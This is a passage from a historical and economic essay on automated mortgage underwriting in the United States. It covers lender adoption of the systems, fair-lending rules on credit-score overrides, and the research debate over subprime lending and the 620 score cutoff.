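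### Fees, savings and the refinancing boom

Immediate savings do not explain why lenders adopted the software. In November 1995, an approval from Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector cost about $400. Fannie Mae charged slightly less per loan, but it also charged several other fees that it did not disclose. Freddie Mac later claimed that Loan Prospector cut closing costs by $300 to $650 a loan. If those figures do not already account for the $400 fee, the net result ranges from a loss of $100 to a saving of $250 a loan.

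Lenders' accounts fit the lower end of that range. A representative of InterFirst, one of the first users, told a trade magazine, "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective." Another lender saw no net saving after paying for the license and usage. Flagstar Bank, also among the first users, listed transaction, equipment and training costs and said the efficiencies were only starting to appear. Fannie Mae cited a 14 percent rise in productivity since 1995 as evidence of a benefit. It calculated this by dividing the industry's yearly lending by the number of industry employees, a ratio that rises whenever business increases and existing staff work harder, even without new software.

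The software also didn't save much time on a typical purchase. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that the first users of Loan Prospector closed loans 3.6 days faster than similar lenders, and the first users of Desktop Underwriter three days faster. Buyers could get an answer on credit in four minutes, but they still spent weeks waiting for an appraisal or a moving date. Refinancing, where nobody has to move, sped up more. In the first version of their paper, *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit* (2018), Foote, Loewenstein and Willen report that the time to close a refinancing fell from around two months in the early 1990s to under 30 business days by the end of the decade. Their figure covers every improvement in processing over those years, so it doesn't isolate the effect of underwriting software.

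The stronger financial motive was that demand for underwriters rose and fell sharply. When interest rates drop, millions of homeowners apply to refinance within a few months, and lenders used to respond by hiring large numbers of underwriters. Countrywide had started its CLUES project because of a "serious shortage of qualified underwriters" during an earlier boom. The lender that saw no net saving from Loan Prospector still expected the systems to lower its costs "in volatile periods". A $400 fee is easier to accept when the alternative is turning away business, and lenders pay it only when they have applications to process, while they must pay salaries even when applications stop.

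Rates fell in 1998 and another refinancing boom followed. American Banker, in its undated article from the late 1990s, says that the software helped lenders handle the boom without adding significant staff. This probably made the change hard to reverse. A lender that had never hired extra underwriters would have had to recruit them to go back to reading every file when business slowed, and that would have been difficult to justify.

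### How quickly lenders adopted it

At first, many lenders signed up for the software but used it little. American Banker reports that when more than 1,000 mortgage originators were using Desktop Underwriter, it was processing an average of 10,000 transactions a month, or fewer than ten per originator. In the first half of 1997, less than a quarter of eligible loans went through either system. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan collected the shares that the two companies gave in their annual reports.

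| | Fannie Mae's purchases processed through Desktop Underwriter | Freddie Mac's purchases processed through Loan Prospector |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 9% | 22% |
| 1998 | 22% | 36% |
| 1999 | 39% | 50% |
| 2000 | 56% | 56% |
| 2001 | 59% | 62% |

The jump in 1998 is larger than it looks because the companies bought far more loans that year. That boom can't fully explain the growth, because Fannie Mae's share rose by 13 percentage points in 1998 and by 17 in each of the next two years. Lenders appear to have kept moving work to the software after they got used to it. Loan Prospector took six years, until January 2001, to process its first 10 million loans and only 17 months to process the next 10 million, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Automated Underwriting Hits Milestone at Freddie Mac*.

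The leveling-off at about 60 percent understates how much of the market had automated. Both companies had once expected to reach 80 to 85 percent, but they agreed to buy loans that some large lenders had put through other systems. Norwest, for example, promised to sell only to Freddie Mac in exchange for permission to use an alternative to Loan Prospector. In 2004, about 85 percent of larger community banks, which were less likely to have their own systems, reported using one of the two companies' systems.

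These shares cover all the loans that the software processed, including every "caution" that an underwriter later approved, so the share it decided was smaller. The systems have remained in use on a similar scale, and in 2023 about two-thirds of all US mortgage originations went through one of them. Unlike the earlier figures, that one also counts loans that neither company bought.

### Lock-in and secret rules

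Freddie Mac would not accept an approval from Desktop Underwriter, and Fannie Mae would not accept one from Loan Prospector. A lender that wanted to compare the two had to enter the loan twice and pay both sets of fees. Each company also used its own data standards, so lenders had to pay separately to connect their other software to each system. Most lenders picked one. Fleet Mortgage, which sold about 60 percent of its loans to Fannie Mae, said it was "impractical" to have two systems and chose Desktop Underwriter first.

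A lender's choice of system then strengthened the business relationship that had led to it. Once the lender had trained its staff on one system, switching to the other company meant starting again. The choice also made a second opinion expensive. If Loan Prospector returned "caution", the lender could pay for manual review or, if it also had Desktop Underwriter, pay to use that.

Until then, Freddie Mac had published the rules that underwriters applied, but it kept Loan Prospector's rules secret. A competitor could write software that followed the public manual guidelines, but that software could not certify a loan that only the secret rules allowed. The difference mattered most for borrowers with large debts. A 1996 newspaper article described Loan Prospector accepting debt-to-income ratios as high as 72 percent, twice the usual written limit. In these early years, the borrowers generally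 had something to offset the risk, such as a strong credit score, a large down payment or substantial savings. By 1999 both companies were allowing high ratios much more widely. A lender that wanted to make these loans and sell them to Freddie Mac had to use Freddie Mac's system, unless it was large enough to negotiate an exception.

Secrecy also made it harder for underwriters to argue their side in a disagreement. An underwriter who thought a manual guideline was too strict could point to the rule and explain why this borrower was different. With Loan Prospector, the underwriter could not see how much weight the model had given each factor. Lenders and borrowers complained about this "black box", and in mid-2000 Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae released partial descriptions. Foote and colleagues report that Freddie Mac named 14 factors and identified the three most important as the borrower's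 total equity, the type of loan and the credit scores. Fannie Mae listed ten factors, of which the credit score was the most critical. Neither company published the weights, so a lender still could not work out why a particular application had failed.

### Larger loans

Loan Prospector applied statistical rules from the start, while Desktop Underwriter kept mostly to the manual guidelines until about 1997. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan used this difference to separate the effect of automation from the effect of new rules. They compared nine lenders that were first to use Loan Prospector with 17 that were first to use Desktop Underwriter. Lenders largely chose the system of the company they already sold loans to, so the choice probably had little to do with any plan to lend more.

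The method is called difference-in-differences:

effect of the new rules = (change at Loan Prospector lenders) − (change at Desktop Underwriter lenders)

Subtracting one group's change in lending from the other's removes any increase after 1994 that both groups shared, whether from an improving economy or from automation making lending easier. To make the groups more alike, the paper compares loans to people of similar income in the same ZIP code and year, and separates the loans by who bought them. It covers about 675,000 home purchase loans made from 1992 to 1996.

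The public records did not include debt-to-income ratios, so Johnson and Tzur-Ilan used the ratio of the loan to yearly income. At 1995 interest rates, housing payments on a loan of 2.5 times income take about 27.5 percent of income. Fairly high payments on other debts, around 8.5 percent of income, would bring a household to the old 36 percent limit. The invented couple, who earn $42,000 a year, want to borrow $108,000, which is 2.6 times their income and slightly above the 2.5 threshold.

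The new rules raised the share of loans above this line by about two percentage points, from an average of 22 percent. The average loan grew by about 5 percent of the borrower's yearly income, which for the couple would be $2,100. The increase was similar for borrowers at all income levels. The share above the line rose by about five points among loans that Loan Prospector's rules could affect, but did not rise among loans that Fannie Mae bought or the government backed, which also had to meet other rules. This supports the explanation that the new rules caused the increase, because if the lenders using Loan Prospector had simply become more aggressive, these other loans should have grown too.

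Automation therefore did not loosen lending by itself. The first Desktop Underwriter copied the manual rules and left loan sizes much as they were. Credit Slips mentions a study of one bank's own system that refused more low- and moderate-income borrowers than manual underwriting had. Loan Prospector, by contrast, changed the standard, and automation let Freddie Mac put the complicated new one into use at many lenders without explaining it to them.

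### The disagreement over house prices

If lenders let people borrow more, buyers can bid more for the same houses. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan tested this in 6,426 ZIP codes by measuring the local market share that the first Loan Prospector users held in 1993, before they had the software. Where that share was 4.4 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, house prices were about 1.8 percent higher by 1996. Prices in these places had not been growing faster beforehand. When they repeated the test with similar lenders that had adopted neither system, the effect disappeared.

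These are good checks, but the effect is surprisingly large for the amount of extra lending. If lenders with 4.4 percent of the market make loans 2.5 percent larger, the average loan in the ZIP code grows by only about 0.1 percent. By the paper's own estimate, the average loan relative to income grew by about 4 percent, so most of the increase must have come from somewhere else. Competing lenders may have loosened their terms to keep customers, or rising prices may have led buyers to expect further rises and borrow more. The market shares may also reflect some other difference between ZIP codes that the checks missed.

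Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also apply their estimate to the whole country and calculate that the spread of the two systems would have raised house prices by 16 percent from 1993 to 2005. This figure is much less reliable. They assume that lenders adopting in 1999 had the same effect as those adopting in 1994, and that effects on one neighborhood relative to another can be added up to a national total. If the supply of money for mortgages had been fixed, easier standards would have pushed up interest rates and canceled part of the effect. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan acknowledge these problems and urge caution about the size of the estimate.

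Foote and colleagues, in their 2018 version, agree that the new technology loosened limits on debt but conclude that it "did not have large effects on housing prices". They expected looser limits to help lower-income buyers most, and so to raise prices in poorer neighborhoods relative to richer ones in the same city. Using price estimates from the housing website Zillow, they found no such change until after 2002. They also found that a net 247,000 homes a year went from rental to owner occupation between 1997 and 1999, whereas earlier the net flow had gone the other way. This could have kept prices from rising, because when a tenant gets a mortgage and buys a house that a landlord used to rent out, the market gains a house for sale as well as a buyer.

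The two papers reach different answers partly because they differ on who received the extra credit. Foote and colleagues found that in the 1990s loan sizes grew most for people with lower incomes. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found an increase at every income level. If they are right, prices would have risen in rich and poor neighborhoods together, and a comparison between the two would not show the effect. They also object that Foote and colleagues assumed lenders adopted the software as soon as it came out. Because adoption was gradual, most of any effect on prices would have come in the late 1990s and afterward, when national prices were rising faster.

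The two price tests also hardly overlap in time, because the Zillow prices begin in April 1996 and Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's main estimate covers 1993 to 1996. The evidence for a local effect in those first years is fairly strong, and Foote and colleagues did not design their test to detect it. Their evidence on rentals is a better argument against the national estimate, because it shows that the supply of homes for owners could expand without new construction. They left the analysis of house prices out of their 2019 version.

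### When many lenders use one rule

Once two lenders rely entirely on Loan Prospector, they apply the same standards instead of their own interpretations of the guidelines. When Freddie Mac changes a rule, it changes for both at once. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan expected this to make house prices in different places move together more closely. They tested this on pairs of counties where different lenders had adopted the same system, adjusting for how closely the counties' incomes and populations moved together.

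Sharing Loan Prospector made prices in different counties move together more. If a lender with 10 percent of the market in one county and a different lender with 10 percent in another both adopted the system, the correlation between the two counties' price growth would rise by an estimated 27 percentage points over the following five years. Few pairs of counties were nearly that connected, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the connection raised the correlation by only about one percentage point. Desktop Underwriter had almost no such effect from 1994 to 1998. An effect appeared once the data ran through 2003, by which time Fannie Mae had replaced its manual rules with statistical ones like Freddie Mac's.

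## 1974 to 2004: how fair-lending law and bank examiners discouraged overrides

Lenders that used Loan Prospector or Desktop Underwriter still had to obey the laws against discrimination. On balance, these laws probably encouraged the move to software, even though they set standards for scoring systems and required lenders to tell applicants why they were refused, which could have slowed it. A scorecard could produce consistent decisions and reasons at little cost per application, and bank examiners could question an underwriter's decision to depart from the score.

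### What counted as a sound scoring system

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* added race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B.

Congress made an exception for age. A lender could use it in a credit system that was "empirically derived" and "demonstrably and statistically sound", as long as the system did not count old age against anyone. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2014) sets out four requirements for such a system:

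- Its data must come from a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from the reasonably recent past.
- Its purpose must be to evaluate applicants in line with the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts.
- Its developers must use accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
- The lender must revalidate it periodically and adjust it as necessary to keep it predictive.

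A lender may buy a system built on other lenders' data, but must test the system on its own borrowers once it has enough of them. If the system fails the test, it loses its legal status for that lender.

Under Regulation B, every other method is a "judgmental system", even if a computer carries it out. GE's expert system, GENIUS, would have been one, because its designers fitted it to experts' grades rather than borrowers' repayment records.

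The difference determines how a lender may use an applicant's age. A qualifying scorecard could give 5 points to applicants under 30 and 15 points to those from 30 to 61, as long as it gave at least 15 to anyone aged 62 or over. In a judgmental system, an underwriter may not mark down a 25-year-old for being young, but may consider age when interpreting another fact, such as a short time in a job. The Federal Reserve's official commentary applies the same distinction when a lender combines a qualifying scorecard with human review, so the formula may score age directly but the reviewer may not.

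This freedom was a weak incentive to automate. BankersOnline's *credit scoring systems under reg b* points out that the definition matters only if a system considers age, so a lender could legally use a scorecard that ignored age even if it didn't pass the four tests.

### Reasons for a refusal

The 1976 amendments also require lenders to notify applicants of a decision, normally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A refused applicant is entitled to the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough for the lender to say that the applicant's score was too low.

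A lender that uses a scorecard derives the reasons from the applicant's points. One common method compares the points for each characteristic with the average among applicants who narrowly passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. Another method compares the points with the maximum available for each characteristic. The table applies both methods to the neighbor from the first section, who scored 110 on the invented scorecard when the cutoff was 120. The averages are also invented.

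| Characteristic | Neighbor's points | Average among those who narrowly passed | Most points available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Share of credit card limits in use | 25 | 27 | 35 |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 25 | 20 | 25 |

The late payment is the main reason under both methods. The second reason is card use if the lender compares the neighbor with people who narrowly passed, or the small down payment if it compares the neighbor's points with the most available. The neighbor might therefore pay down a credit card or save for a larger down payment, depending on which method the lender chose when it set up its notices. In its handbook *Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2000), the OCC told examiners to find out which method a bank used and compare it with the examples in the official commentary.

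An underwriter can also give reasons, and often more helpful ones. But whether the stated reason actually decided the case is hard to check, especially if the underwriter's judgment was largely intuitive. Anyone with the scorecard can recalculate an applicant's result and get the same answer.

The duty is more complicated when a score only determines how strictly an underwriter reviews the file. In its 1995 letter, Freddie Mac allowed lenders to accept a somewhat high debt-to-income ratio from a borrower with a score of 720 or more. If a lender refused an applicant with a score of 650 for having the same ratio, then under the OCC's procedures the notice should give the ratio and also explain what kept the score too low for the more lenient review.

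These notices can help catch errors that a lender's own tests miss. If a stranger's unpaid debt has lowered the couple's score, a notice citing a serious delinquency gives them a reason to check their credit report. But the notice arrives after the refusal, and the couple have to recognize the mistake and get it corrected. Kevin Stein of the California Reinvestment Committee cited an Oakland counseling center's estimate that at least half the credit reports its counselors reviewed contained errors. His comments appeared in *Perspectives on Credit Scoring and Fair Mortgage Lending*, a 2002 collection of essays from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The center's clients were probably not typical borrowers, but Stein was concerned that people with few resources would struggle to find and fix such mistakes.

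### The bulletin of May 1997

On May 20, 1997, the OCC sent national banks and its own examiners a bulletin, *Credit Scoring Models*, after examiners had found banks misusing scorecards. Some banks had untrained staff monitoring their models or lacked the data to check them. Others used models on products, applicants or regions the models weren't designed for, and some overrode the scores too often.

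The OCC wanted banks to start comparing each model's predictions with borrowers' behavior soon after introducing the model. It explained that a model can keep ranking borrowers correctly while becoming badly wrong about how many will default. In its example, a score of 200 at first means 60 good accounts for each bad one, but only 30 after conditions change. Higher scores are still safer than lower ones, so the model's developer might call it valid, but at that score the bank now has twice as many bad accounts for each good one.

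On the invented scorecard, where 20 points double the odds, the same change would raise the break-even cutoff from 120 to 140. The couple's 130 points would no longer be enough, even though their finances had not changed.

The OCC expected banks to test models they used for purposes outside the models' design. Its example was a bank that scored applicants for $1 million loans with a model built for business loans under $250,000. A bank entering a new market could use a similar model temporarily, but it should first analyze whether the new applicants resembled the old ones and validate the model once it had enough results. The OCC also warned that banks had used small-business models only in prosperous times and should retest them in a downturn.

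The bulletin sorted overrides by their reasons. A policy override follows a special rule that management has set for certain applications. An informational override relies on a fact the model lacks, such as large deposits at the bank. An intuitive override rests on "gut feeling". Banks were supposed to track each kind, measure how the resulting loans performed, and set a maximum override rate. The OCC added that banks should phase out overrides "not demonstrated to be effective" as soon as possible.

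The OCC accepted that a reasonable override rate depended on the product and on whether the bank used the model to inform decisions or to make them. It also allowed for more overrides while a bank moved from a judgmental system to an automated one, and expected them to decline as staff gained confidence and automation became established.

The OCC's way of counting overrides raised the rates of banks that deliberately left borderline cases to people. Some banks sent every applicant who scored between 190 and 210 to an analyst and left these cases out of their override figures. The OCC called this inappropriate and told them to treat 210 as the cutoff. Suppose 250 applicants score below 190 and analysts approve five of them, while another 100 score between 190 and 210 and analysts approve 60. The bank would have reported an override rate of 2 percent among low scorers. By the OCC's method,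 the rate is 65 out of 350, or about 19 percent.

The OCC had good reason to want these cases counted, because the results for marginal applicants help show whether the scorecard works. But counting them this way makes a planned division of labor look like frequent disregard for the model. A bank worried about its override rate could lower it by narrowing the band and deciding more of the close cases by score.

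### The 10 percent rule that nobody wrote down

In December 1999 a reader asked the trade newsletter Compliance Action (1999) whether it was true that examiners would look for discrimination if a bank overrode more than 10 percent of its scores. The newsletter replied that the "word on the street" was that examiners, at least at the OCC, were using a 10 percent guideline, but that the examination procedures did not contain it.

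The bulletin contains no such figure either. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, which the OCC shared with the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies, list "relatively high percentages" of overrides as a warning sign but give no threshold. The newsletter's answer is hearsay, though individual examiners may well have used 10 percent as a rule of thumb.

It is also unclear what the 10 percent was a percentage of. The OCC recommended two separate rates:

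high-side rate = applicants refused above the cutoff ÷ all applicants above it

low-side rate = applicants approved below the cutoff ÷ all applicants below it

If 800 of 1,000 applicants score above the cutoff and loan officers refuse 24 of them, the high-side override rate is 3 percent. If the officers also approve 36 of the 200 who score below it, the low-side rate is 18 percent. Together, these overrides make up 6 percent of all applications. The same bank could be well inside the supposed limit or far outside it, depending on which rate is used.

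An unwritten limit may have discouraged more overrides than a written one would have, because a bank that does not know the limit has reason to stay well below it. Compliance Action advised lenders to audit their overrides once the rate reached 5 percent or even less, and suggested looking for any loan officer "who believes that he or she knows better than the system".

The newsletter also suggested an unfair test of such officers. It said that if a disproportionate number of a lender's bad loans had scored below the cutoff, this was "concrete evidence that the system works (and the loan officer doesn't)". But loans below the cutoff should go bad more often, because the cutoff is meant to screen out riskier applicants. Suppose an officer approves 300 people who score 110 on the invented scorecard, about 20 of whom should default. If only 16 do, the officer has picked better risks than the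 lender would have by using the score alone, yet these loans still go bad more often than loans above the cutoff. The right test compares the number of defaults with the number predicted from the same people's scores, which is closer to what the OCC meant by measuring the quality of overrides.

### Why following the score was safer

Fair-lending law distinguishes between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating similar applicants differently because of race or another protected characteristic, and examiners can find it without evidence of conscious prejudice. Disparate impact means applying the same rule to everyone when the rule disproportionately excludes a protected group, unless the lender can justify it as a business necessity and no less discriminatory rule would achieve the same end.

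A bank that relied only on the score had a strong defense against a charge of disparate treatment. The OCC explained in its bulletin that two applicants with different scores at such a bank are not "similarly situated", so the bank may give them different results. The OCC was also lenient about disparate impact. It would accept a variable in a validated system if the variable was statistically related to repayment and had an understandable connection to the applicant's creditworthiness. But it said it would closely scrutinize a bank that replaced or reweighted a variable the model's vendor had found predictive.

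An override exposed the bank to a different kind of examination. Suppose the cutoff is 120, and an underwriter approves a white applicant with a score of 100 because the applicant has large deposits at the bank. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures Appendix* tells examiners to check whether the same reason applied to any minority applicant whom the bank refused with a score of 100 or more. Examiners can therefore compare this one approval with every such refusal. If the underwriter had followed the score, they would have had no exception to compare.

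Making the exception would earn the lender the profit on one loan but risk an investigation and possibly a lawsuit. The 1976 amendments allow punitive damages of up to $10,000 for an individual applicant, on top of actual losses, and let the Attorney General sue over a pattern of discrimination. An underwriter with a marginal case was safer declining it and citing the score.

The Justice Department's case against Deposit Guaranty National Bank in Mississippi served as a warning about overrides. According to the complaint in *United States of America v. Deposit Guaranty National Bank*, branch loan officers had broad discretion to override scores on home improvement loans from 1995 to 1998. The bank refused 32 percent of black applicants and 8.9 percent of white applicants, although these figures include the third of applications that it did not score. The government alleged that, among applicants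 for scored loans, black applicants were at least three times as likely to be rejected as white applicants after adjusting for other underwriting factors.

The Justice Department alleged that Deposit Guaranty National Bank discriminated through human overrides of its credit scoring system. The bank denied discriminating but agreed in September 1999 to pay $3 million to an estimated 250 applicants. *Deposit Guaranty National Bank to Settle Allegations of Lending Discrimination* (1999) describes the case as the department's first about underwriting based partly on a credit scoring system.

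### What examiners were trying to prevent

The examiners' concern was reasonable because officers who make exceptions for only some applicants are likely to favor people they know or find easiest to trust. Researchers have since measured racial disparities in overrides. Wayne Rushton, the OCC official who signed the bulletin, told American Banker that overrides were acceptable if banks made them "on a fair and equal basis" (*OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*).

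The Justice Department's settlement with Deposit Guaranty also left some decisions to people. Under it, branch officers lost their discretion, and the bank's new owner continued to limit the percentage of overrides. But senior underwriters had to review every refusal, and a small group of managers could still depart from the score. Oversight of individual cases therefore continued at headquarters, where the bank could monitor it more easily. However, the people who could make exceptions no longer met the borrower, so they could use soft information only if a branch officer wrote it down.

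Following a score did not remove all legal risk. *The Attorney General's 1999 Annual Report to Congress* (2000) describes a suit against Associates National Bank for allegedly requiring higher scores from people who applied for credit cards on its Spanish-language form. Staff who applied those cutoffs exactly would have carried out the alleged discrimination. An employee can also treat applicants unequally before scoring, by helping one explain a doubtful debt and entering another's without offering the same help. The OCC warned about this and asked for controls before, during and after scoring.

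Regulators also required much more system-level oversight from banks that used scoring than from banks whose underwriters simply read files. A bank that relied on the model alone had to validate it with particular care, and one that combined it with human judgment had to confirm that both were sound. The OCC and the Federal Reserve addressed this kind of testing again in their 2011 model-risk guidance. These requirements made scoring more expensive, but a bank could spread the cost of validating a model over all the loans it scored. It had to document each override separately, so compliance was still cheaper when it followed the score.

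Mortgages offer a further reason not to blame regulators. Stanley Longhofer, an economist writing in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis collection, argued that approving a loan that Desktop Underwriter or Loan Prospector had referred was not really an "override", because the software leaves these "maybes" for a person to decide. He thought that limiting this review to prevent bias would hurt minority and lower-income applicants most, because they were more likely to have unusual files that a model could not assess.

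Longhofer acknowledged that lenders might be too reluctant to reverse the software, because the review took too much effort or because the loan might be hard to sell. Stein complained that second reviews could seem "more theoretical than real" and merely confirm the first refusal. Chris Aldridge, a vice president at Fifth Third Bank, said a committee there met weekly to reconsider every mortgage refused to a minority applicant. Fair-lending concerns could therefore also lead a bank to add human review, at least for refusals.

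No study in this period measured how many overrides regulation prevented. The timing suggests that regulation reinforced a change already under way. By the end of 1999, the year of the Deposit Guaranty settlement, Loan Prospector was processing half of Freddie Mac's purchases. The OCC supervised only national banks, so its examiners did not count overrides at independent mortgage companies such as Countrywide. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covered those companies too, but they had automated for their own reasons.

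### Opening part of the black box

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, "creditor" can include a potential buyer who influences a lending decision by indicating whether it will purchase the loan. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did much like this through their software. However, they left the formal refusal to the lender, who normally had to explain it, and this was awkward when the lender did not know the rules behind a "caution".

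Secrecy also bothered people outside the industry. Stein recalled reports from 1996 that Lawrence Lindsey, then a Federal Reserve governor, had been refused a Toys "R" Us credit card, apparently because too many lenders had checked his credit record. Lenders then looked harder at whether they were rejecting good borrowers because of frequent credit checks. Stein doubted that refusals of low-income or immigrant applicants had ever led lenders to do the same.

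In mid-2000, after complaints about the "black box", the two companies released lists of rating factors without the weights. The OCC made the same distinction in its handbook that December, telling examiners that a scoring system's variables were not proprietary information, although the weights might be.

Stein pointed out that people who know how a score works can raise it by opening or closing accounts, and asked whether this makes them any more likely to repay. If it doesn't, publishing more about how scores work would make them less accurate. Dan Immergluck, a researcher and fair-lending advocate writing in the same collection, worried that even with greater disclosure, scoring could remain so complicated that many applicants would not understand why a lender had refused them or how to improve their chances.

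The lists helped underwriters see which facts could still justify an exception. An informational override needs a fact that the model has not counted. Once Freddie Mac had named the borrower's total equity as a factor, an underwriter knew that a large down payment was not new evidence in favor of a loan marked "caution". A documented illness could still be new evidence if it explained a year of late payments and the borrower had recovered.

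## 2000 to 2006: credit scores in subprime lending and the information lenders stopped collecting

Subprime lenders served borrowers with poor credit records at higher interest rates. In the early 2000s, these lenders had less and less reason to spend time and money finding facts that a model left out, because they sold most of the loans to investors. The investors saw the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio and a few other recorded facts, and priced the loans on those. Economists disagree about how far the sales made lenders careless, but loan records from these years suggest that a default model can fail because people have stopped checking what it leaves out.

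### From refusing risk to pricing it

Freddie Mac adopted the FICO score to help lenders turn away borrowers who were too risky. Poon calls this "control-by-screening". The lender separates applicants who deserve credit from those who don't, and offers everyone it accepts much the same terms. A score also allows what Poon calls "control-by-risk", in which the lender accepts people at many levels of risk and charges each level a different price.

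The neighbor from the first section had odds of about 14 to 1, and the lender declined the loan because it needed 20 to 1 to break even. If the lender charges enough interest to earn $1,500 on a good loan instead of $1,000, it needs only about 13 to 1, and the neighbor becomes a profitable customer even though the formula and the score haven't changed. But the higher payments may push some borrowers into default, so a lender can't cover every level of risk by charging more interest.

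To sell such loans, a lender also had to convince investors that it had judged the risk correctly. Before the mid-1990s, the rating agencies that grade securities for investors described a pool of mortgages by its overall features, such as the average interest rate and the geographic spread of the houses. They had no common measure of each borrower's credit. Freddie Mac then worked with Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the agencies, to extend Loan Prospector to subprime loans. S&P's own rating system, LEVELS, dates from about 1996 and assessed each loan in a pool using the borrower's FICO score.

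S&P also tested other companies' underwriting software. A developer sent S&P 10,000 to 15,000 randomly chosen loans from three years of lending, plus 1,000 bad ones, and promised not to change the software without telling the agency. S&P repeated the test twice a year. Because it used FICO scores as a benchmark in these tests, developers had a strong reason to build the scores into their systems. In 1998, half of prime loans and 30 percent of nonprime loans had a credit score in their data files. By 2003, nearly all did.

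The lender that approved a loan, the agency that rated the pool and the investor who bought the securities could now all use the same credit score. Investors had come to depend on it, as Fannie Mae's experience shows. After a political dispute about the secrecy of the scores, Fannie Mae stopped using them in Desktop Underwriter's assessment of risk, but it still required lenders to submit one with every loan. Poon infers that Fannie Mae needed the scores to describe its securities to investors, even though it no longer needed them to judge borrowers.

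Subprime lenders took risk-based pricing furthest. One of them, First Franklin, used the slogan "Score it, price it, close it". Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac typically offered one rate to everyone who qualified for a given product, while the new lenders could have hundreds of price levels. Private firms' share of new mortgage securities rose from 24 percent in 2003 to 57 percent in the first half of 2006. Their subprime issues grew from $37 billion in the first quarter of 2003 to $114 billion in the same quarter of 2006.

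Poon's account is convincing about how the score spread, but weaker as an explanation of the subprime boom. It relies partly on interviews with former Fair Isaac staff and on S&P's publications, and both companies had reason to emphasize the score's importance. Poon acknowledges that subprime lending could have developed with several competing measures, but argues that loans would then have been harder to compare and sell. The score also does little to explain the boom's timing, because S&P was promoting it several years earlier.

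### The line at 620

Freddie Mac's 1995 letter had set thresholds at credit scores of both 620 and 660. Poon treats 660 as the border between prime and subprime, and Federal Reserve manuals also report it as the industry benchmark. The main dispute among economists is about 620, where they noticed an unusual pattern in defaults.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, used a regression discontinuity design to compare borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620. A borrower with a score of 621 is almost exactly as risky as one with 619, but Keys and colleagues argued that investors had adopted 620 as a rule of thumb, which made loans to borrowers just above it easier for lenders to sell. Any sudden difference in repayment between the two groups would then come from how lenders treated them.

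Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues used records of more than a million home purchase loans from 2001 to 2006, all securitized outside Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They focused on low-documentation loans, for which the borrower provided no proof of income. There were more than twice as many of these loans just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. Those above 620 should have been slightly safer, but they defaulted more often within two years. The difference was about one percentage point, or 20 percent of the average default rate of 5 percent. The published version of the paper (2010) gives a range of 10 to 25 percent for this relative difference.

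Suppose that 100 people apply with a credit score of 619 and another 100 with a score of 621, and that six in each group would default if given a loan. The lender approves everyone with a 621, so 6 percent of those loans default. It investigates the applicants with a 619 more carefully and approves only 40, two of whom default, a rate of 5 percent. Because of the extra screening, the borrowers with the lower score default less often.

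Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders investigated borrowers below the cutoff because they might have to keep those loans. As a check, the researchers looked at full-documentation loans, where lenders had less left to discover because the files already contained proof of income and assets. The cutoff for these loans was 600. There were again about twice as many loans above the cutoff as below it, but default rates did not differ significantly.

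Ryan Bubb, a law professor, and Alex Kaufman, a Federal Reserve economist, offered a simpler explanation in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae had told lenders to review applications with scores below 620 more cautiously. A lender that followed this instruction would produce the same jump in defaults even if it was equally likely to sell every loan. A sharp cutoff also makes sense because collecting more information about an applicant has a fixed cost, so it is worthwhile only below some score.

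The two explanations predict different patterns in the share of loans that lenders sold. Keys and colleagues' main data contained only securitized loans, so it showed that the number sold jumped at 620 but not whether the share did. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans at 619 and sells 80, and makes 200 at 620 and sells 160. The number sold doubles, but the chance of having to keep any one loan is 20 percent at both scores, so the lender has no more reason to be careful at 619 than at 620.

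Bubb and Kaufman used different records, which included loans the lenders had kept. The number of loans and their default rate both jumped at credit scores of 620 and 660, but the share of loans sold did not. This is a serious problem for the first explanation, which requires that share to change.

Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had combined two separate markets. They thought only private buyers used the 620 rule, and that including loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had hidden the jump in sales. Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, found that the markets overlapped. Of the loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy, 18 percent had belonged at different times to one of those companies and to a private securitizer.

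They also found the jump in defaults, without a jump in sales, among loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy and among loans made in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had collapsed. The 620 cutoff was already visible in loans from 1997 to 2000 and grew more pronounced through at least 2010. If private buyers had been the only cause, the cutoff should have faded when they disappeared.

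Researchers also disagreed about the sizes of the effects. In data from a single lender, Keys and colleagues found that at a credit score of 620, the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 percentage points, from over 90 percent, while the default rate rose by 10 points, from about 12 percent. Bubb and Kaufman considered it implausible that a change in sales this small could have an effect this large. The change is somewhat larger relative to the loans the lender kept. If it sold 92 percent of its loans below 620, the share it kept fell from 8 percent to 6.3 percent, a drop of about a fifth. Even so, it is hard to see how this would nearly double the default rate.

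Restricting the study to low-documentation loans was also questionable. Whether a lender asks for proof of income is part of how carefully it screens borrowers, and the share of low-documentation loans jumps at a credit score of 620. The restriction therefore selects loans partly by the behavior the study was meant to measure.

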